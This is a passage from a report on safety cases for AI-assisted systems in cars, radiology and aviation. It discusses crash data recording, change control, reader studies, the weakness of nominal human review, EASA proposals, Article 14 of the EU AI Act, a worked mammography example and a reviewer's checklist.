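- In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing about the crash, for reasons the NTSB could not determine. Investigators therefore don't know whether the car's sensors detected the stopped Honda, or whether it gave a collision warning.
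- In Philadelphia, the same computer saved only the last two seconds before impact, with very low-resolution pictures.
- The camera system saved only five seconds of the driver's gaze in each crash, too little to show how attention had changed over the trip.

The police could not read the BlueCruise data. The NTSB needed help from Ford, which needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, investigators could not have established that the system was on.

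US law did not require Ford to record any of this. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain serious crashes if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but the deadline starts only when the company learns of the crash. A carmaker that collects less data may therefore have less to report. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35. Tesla had learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars sent, whereas Ford had learned of at most two that way. The difference is weak evidence of which system is safer, especially since the NTSB's figures don't include the miles driven with each one.

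The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes, and to record alerts, faults and whether the system was on. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA has lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add data on automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so.

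Without waiting for a rule, a carmaker can simulate a crash signal in a test car before release and check how soon the right team learns of it and whether the record shows what the driver saw, heard and did.

### Changes that reopen the evidence

Monitoring may lead a team to change the product, and a change can invalidate earlier tests even if nobody retrains the model.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
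|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The precision of alerts, and what users infer when there is no alert | Count alerts and misses on local cases, then test readers on the cases whose result changed |
| New layout | What users notice, and in what order | Comprehension test, then a reader study with wrong outputs |
| New alert sound | Whether users recognise it | Simulator test with every other sound that could occur at the same time |
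| New user group | Error rates measured with more or less experienced people | Reader or simulator study with the new group |
| New workflow | Who catches an error, and how much time they have | Supervised use |

For example, a hospital might adopt the AI used in the MASAI trial but have residents read the low-risk examinations alone. The trial would then no longer be good evidence for that hospital, even though the model and the screen would be the same.

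*From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software updates. Under US rules, the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. A new threshold or layout can therefore require clearance even if the model is not retrained. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs clearance and must document it.

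A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorize planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what risks it could create. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If a plan covers a change to the model's threshold but tests only sensitivity and specificity, it would miss how users respond to the change, so an assessor should check that the plan includes tests with people.

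The FDA's 2016 usability guidance recommends that manufacturers identify the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, then test the final design in realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Even if all 15 complete a task without failure, the result supports a success rate of only 82%, so such a test is better at finding faults than at proving that they are rare.

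FDA clearance doesn't guarantee that anyone has measured how users perform with the device. MedTech Dive reports that most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which does not generally require clinical studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public information on 691 devices and found user error listed as a risk for only 30. A hospital that wants to know how users performed will usually have to ask the manufacturer for the usability report, including details of who took part and how many of the outputs they saw were wrong.

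## Writing the safety argument for the interface and the operator

Usability reports, reader studies and alert logs record what happened in a test. In a safety case, the team has to explain what those results prove. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases about autonomous systems that use machine learning, and they build each case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "radiologists know what the amber box means". Evidence is a fact, such as the result of a comprehension test, and an argument is the reason the fact supports the claim. A claim made without support is an assumption.

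Bloomfield and colleagues also ask writers to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log of radiologists misreading the box. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery that everyone who passed the test had helped design the screen.

The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a learned sensor and later changes, but none covers the operator. Specialists disagree about how much credit a safety case may claim for the operator. Some leave people out of the safety argument for the model. Others want evidence about the operator, as they would for any other part of the system, and some would give human review no credit until someone has measured its effect.

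### Keeping people out of the model's argument

York's AMLAS method covers only the machine-learning component, and the safety case for the whole system has to cover the people who use it. Keeping the two arguments separate helps a company that sells a detector to 200 hospitals, because it can't know all their radiologists but can do most of the safety work once. If only the screen changes, the evidence about the model is still valid.

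In 2022 the York researchers published SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a companion method for the system-level safety case. Over its eight stages, the team describes where the system will operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, defines how the system should stay safe and derives requirements. It then gathers evidence about the design, the handling of failures, operation outside the intended setting, and verification. An AMLAS argument supports the claims about any learned component. The 2025 BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues places both methods within a wider ethical argument, which also covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks.

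The York researchers expect evidence about people, but not in the model's argument, and the danger is that nobody provides it. A carmaker has a team responsible for the whole vehicle, but a small hospital that buys a radiology tool may have no one to write a system-level case. Its staff may then treat the manufacturer's argument as if it covered their department. The hospital would also have to adapt SACE, which is designed for autonomous systems, to a tool that only advises.

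Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain how a system can pass several separate reviews and still have a dangerous fault. In their example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, while security testers look for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group checks whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. In the same way, a model team and a clinical team can both leave the interface unchecked. To prevent this, the model's safety argument should list its assumptions about the display and the user, and a named organisation should agree to check each one.

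### Asking for evidence about the operator

A report on the website of the ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the entire system before focusing hazard analysis on the AI component. It also recommends using human-factors methods to help operators build appropriate trust. Similarly, after the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB and GAMA called for validation of the assumptions about pilots used in safety assessments. On this view, the radiologist is part of the system, and the safety case needs evidence of how radiologists perform with the specific tool, display and workload.

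One objection to collecting this evidence is the cost. If 12 radiologists each read 150 examinations twice, at a minute per reading, the study takes 60 hours of their time, plus the work of collecting the cases. That seems affordable for a tool that will process hundreds of thousands of examinations. Evidence about rare failures costs far more, because a team may need hundreds of trials without a failure. EASA (2026) recommends matching the effort to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A team that can't afford the evidence can also make a safety argument that relies less on the operator, for instance by limiting a car's speed to what its automatic brakes can handle.

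A measured rate is still useful when people vary, as long as the variation is measured too. Suppose ten radiologists dismiss 8% of correct flags on average. All ten might dismiss about 8%, or eight might dismiss 4% and the other two 24%. A claim about the average would be true in either case. A better claim also sets a limit for each radiologist, and the hospital checks it again as staff come and go.

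### Giving no credit until someone has measured the effect

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

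The equivalent rule in a safety case is that human review earns no credit until someone has measured its effect. EASA recommends a similar rule for AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is dependable enough. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A radiologist who sees the AI's marks before searching the image is not checking its output independently in this sense.

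A team can keep a check without relying on it, by designing everything else as if the check did not exist. Any errors the reviewer catches then add safety beyond what the team claimed. This matters when errors are so rare that no one can measure how often people catch them. The rule can seem too harsh in these cases, because a manager might cut a useful check that earns no credit in the safety argument.

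A more serious problem is that reviewers can make the result worse than in the "no credit" case. If a model misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist gets no credit, the joint miss rate appears to be 10%. But radiologists who also dismiss 15% of correct flags can raise it to 23.5%. The rule must therefore also count the errors that reviewers introduce.

With that addition, a team can use all three approaches in one case. The manufacturer writes the safety argument for the model and passes its assumptions on to the hospital or carmaker. That organization then adds evidence about operators and uses the worst plausible value for any quantity that hasn't been measured.

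### Who gets the blame

Nominal oversight can also move blame onto the person who provides it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) makes this argument about the usual arrangement, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician checks it. The paper warns that this can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI. The clinician remains legally accountable for the decision without enough understanding of the recommendation or practical control over it.

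Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, raise the same concern about industrial workers. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that those who design, manufacture and deploy such systems must be accountable for them.

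The Tempe crash is a harder case. The operator had been looking at her phone, but Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and braking had left little protection against a distracted operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Companies could make this problem worse by using evidence about operators only to show that the operator failed, but the same evidence can also protect operators. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital with a similar result for its own tool can't claim that an attentive expert would have caught the error. It has knowingly accepted that some errors will get through, and it should record who made that decision.

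A safety case can assign each claim to an organisation that can change the relevant conditions. A manufacturer controls the threshold and the display, and a hospital controls the reading time and the training. A radiologist can reasonably answer for opening the images and reporting honestly, but not for failing to compensate for a screen that most colleagues also misread. The safety case can't settle who is liable, because courts apply their own tests of negligence.

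### A worked argument for a mammography tool

In an invented screening programme, two radiologists read every examination and together miss 180 of every 1,000 cancers. The programme wants to replace one of them with an AI tool. The remaining radiologist would record a first reading, then see the tool's marks and decide whether to recall the patient. The top claim could be:

*In this programme, one radiologist using version 4.2 of the tool misses no more cancers, and recalls no more healthy patients, than two radiologists do now.*

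The claim names the place, the version and the comparison. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of argument comparative in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They point out that AI developers often compare a system with human practice that nobody has formally certified. Here, the figure of 180 needs its own evidence. If it comes from a period when the programme used older X-ray machines, the tool could match it and still be worse than two radiologists today.

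Five claims support the top one.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing preserves the meaning of the output | Tests that follow known images from model to screen in every viewing mode | The hospital runs the viewer version that the team tested | A mark appears on the wrong breast, or more than 1% of flags go missing |
| Users understand the display | Radiologists from several hospitals explain what a mark, a score and a blank mean | Colours and words mean the same in their other software | One radiologist in ten takes a blank to mean that the patient has no cancer |
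| Alerts prompt timely action | A reader study with correct flags, and delivery times from a trial installation | The clinic has no more false alerts than the study did | Radiologists dismiss 10% of correct flags |
| Users catch enough of the model's errors | A reader study with cancers this model missed and healthy patients it flagged | Readers search as carefully at work as in the study | Radiologists miss 80% of the cancers the model missed |
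| Changes are controlled | A record of every change and the tests the team repeated | The supplier announces every update | A new threshold reaches the clinic before anyone has tested readers with it |

Some of these findings come from a calculation of how many cancers the programme would miss. The calculation extends the joint error formula to cover flags that get lost or arrive late, again with invented figures.

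| What happens to the cancer | Cancers | Share the radiologist misses | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not flag it | 120 | 70% | 84 |
| Processing loses the flag | 9 | 70% | 6 |
| The flag arrives after the radiologist signs | 18 | 70% | 13 |
| The flag appears in time | 853 | 8% | 68 |
| All | 1,000 | | 171 |

The total is only slightly below 180. If radiologists dismissed 10% of timely flags instead of 8%, the programme would miss 188 cancers. If they missed 80% of cancers without a timely flag instead of 70%, it would miss 186. Either result would defeat the top claim even if the model performed as its manufacturer promised. The 70% figure is probably too pessimistic for lost and late flags, because the model tends to find the easier cancers.

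The writer must also explain why these claims are enough to support the top one. Bloomfield and colleagues call this justification a side claim. Here, the side claim is that every cancer falls into exactly one row of the table. A reviewer can challenge it by looking for a missing row, such as one for examinations that the tool refuses to process. The team also needs a similar table for healthy patients to support the part of the top claim about recalls.

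Uncertainty is a bigger problem. Suppose the 70% comes from a reader study that included 40 cancers the model had missed. If readers tend to miss the same cancers as one another, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 84%, and the programme would then miss about 192 cancers. With 400 such cancers, the upper figure would fall to about 74% and the total to about 178, which still leaves out the uncertainty in the 8%. But because the model misses 12% of cancers, finding 400 that it missed would take a collection of more than 3,300 cancers.

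This argument therefore doesn't yet justify removing a radiologist. It could justify supervised use in which the second radiologist keeps reading every examination without seeing the tool's output. The hospital would learn what the new arrangement misses, and patients would keep the protection they have now. The hospital could instead test the top claim directly by running a randomized trial of the whole arrangement.

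The claim about changes may be the hardest to keep true. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before changing the model, threshold or display. It can also run a fixed set of test images every week and check whether the outputs have changed.

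### Why "a radiologist reviews every result" is weak evidence

Safety documents often contain a sentence like this one. It may be true, but it describes what the staff do and not how many errors they catch. If the radiologist in the invented programme missed only 20% of the cancers that had no timely flag, the programme would miss about 98 cancers in every 1,000. If the radiologist missed all of them, it would miss 215 in every 1,000. The sentence would be true in both cases, yet the first programme would be much safer than current practice and the second more dangerous.

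A record of how often reviewers disagree with the tool is weak evidence of whether they catch its errors. If the tool is wrong on 30 of 1,000 examinations, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time, while one who catches half of its errors and never wrongly overrules it still agrees 98.5% of the time. An auditor could tell the two reviewers apart much faster if the reading list included known cancers that the tool had missed.

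The sentence can become useful evidence if the team adds what the radiologist sees before deciding, how long they have, whether they may overrule the tool without penalty, and what share of its errors radiologists caught in a test under those conditions.

### EASA's separate treatment of models and people

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence about both the model and its users, but treats the two separately. A 2024 EASA concept paper has one chapter on AI assurance, which covers how developers train and test the model. Another chapter, on human factors, covers cooperation between people and AI, the style of the interface, and the management of errors and failures. The paper also splits explainability between the two chapters. Explanations for developers and for analysis after a flight come under AI assurance, while explanations for the person using the system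 come under human factors.

Waller's late 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethics assessment to human factors. This is probably a better place for it, because a design team can test for over-reliance and change the display if it finds any.

In its 2026 account, EASA recommends considering these themes together instead of as separate checklists, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing would have had difficulty defending its assumptions about MCAS if asked this.

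EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposed specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the specifications cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying the framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

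The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. That would establish who is in charge, but it would not ensure that they can do the job, since the crew of Air France 447 had full authority over their aircraft when it stalled and crashed.

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation (Level 3), where the human may be remote or absent. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had still not answered the comments on the 2025 proposal. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to areas of aviation such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial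 intelligence trustworthiness* lists the regulations that this work is likely to amend.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) schedules the decision on the general framework for 2027. Until then, EASA can use its guidance in individual certification projects, but an applicant can't cite the proposal as a rule in force.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design, including the interface, must enable those people to:

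- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses the concern about liability sinks, because a hospital can't meet the requirement just by naming a radiologist on a form.

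Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. It calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not reduce the bias much. A manufacturer could supply a warning about over-reliance, a training course and an override button, and users might still follow most of the tool's wrong answers. Evidence from a reader study would make a claim of effective oversight much more convincing.

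The article's scope depends on the product. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, changed that scope for some products and postponed the dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the amendment was in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Product | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
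| AI medical device that a notified body must examine, such as a mammography tool | Yes, alongside the medical device rules | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk system that is not part of a regulated product, such as one that ranks job applicants | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Car | No, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules | No single date |
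| Aircraft | No, but aviation rules must take the requirements into account | EASA plans to decide on its general framework in 2027 |
| Machinery, such as a forklift | No longer | The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules |

According to Taylor Wessing, lawmakers considered moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act that works through sector rules, which covers cars and aircraft, but did not adopt the proposal. MedTech Europe, the trade association, had wanted a single route through the medical device rules, and was disappointed that industrial AI received an exemption and medical technology did not (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Two sets of rules add work, but a manufacturer can limit it by using one reader study as evidence for both, since both concern whether people can use the tool safely.

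Because of the postponement, a hospital buying a mammography tool in 2027 also can't assume that the tool complies with Article 14. Devices on the market before the 2028 date can stay exempt from these requirements until their design changes significantly. The hospital can still ask for the same evidence in its contract.

When AI is only one part of a product, whether it is classed as high-risk depends largely on whether the law counts that part as a "safety component". The European Parliament reports that the amendment narrowed this definition. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing it further could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. This change affects the mammography tool less because the tool is itself the regulated product.

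### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the top claim describe what the model and its users achieve together, and does it name the setting, the version and the comparison?
2. Who has agreed to check each assumption that the model's argument makes about the display and the user?
3. Does every claim about people come with a measurement? If not, has the team used the worst plausible value and counted errors that reviewers might add?
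4. Did the test users see this model's own mistakes, on the final display, without knowing which outputs were wrong?
5. Does the top claim survive if you replace each average with the unfavourable end of its uncertainty range, and with the result for the weakest group of users?
6. What finding would make the team withdraw each claim, and who is looking for it now that the product is in use?
7. Does the person who must catch errors have the time, information and authority to do so?
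8. Which changes to the model, threshold, display, staff or workflow reopen the argument, and how would the hospital, airline or carmaker find out about them?
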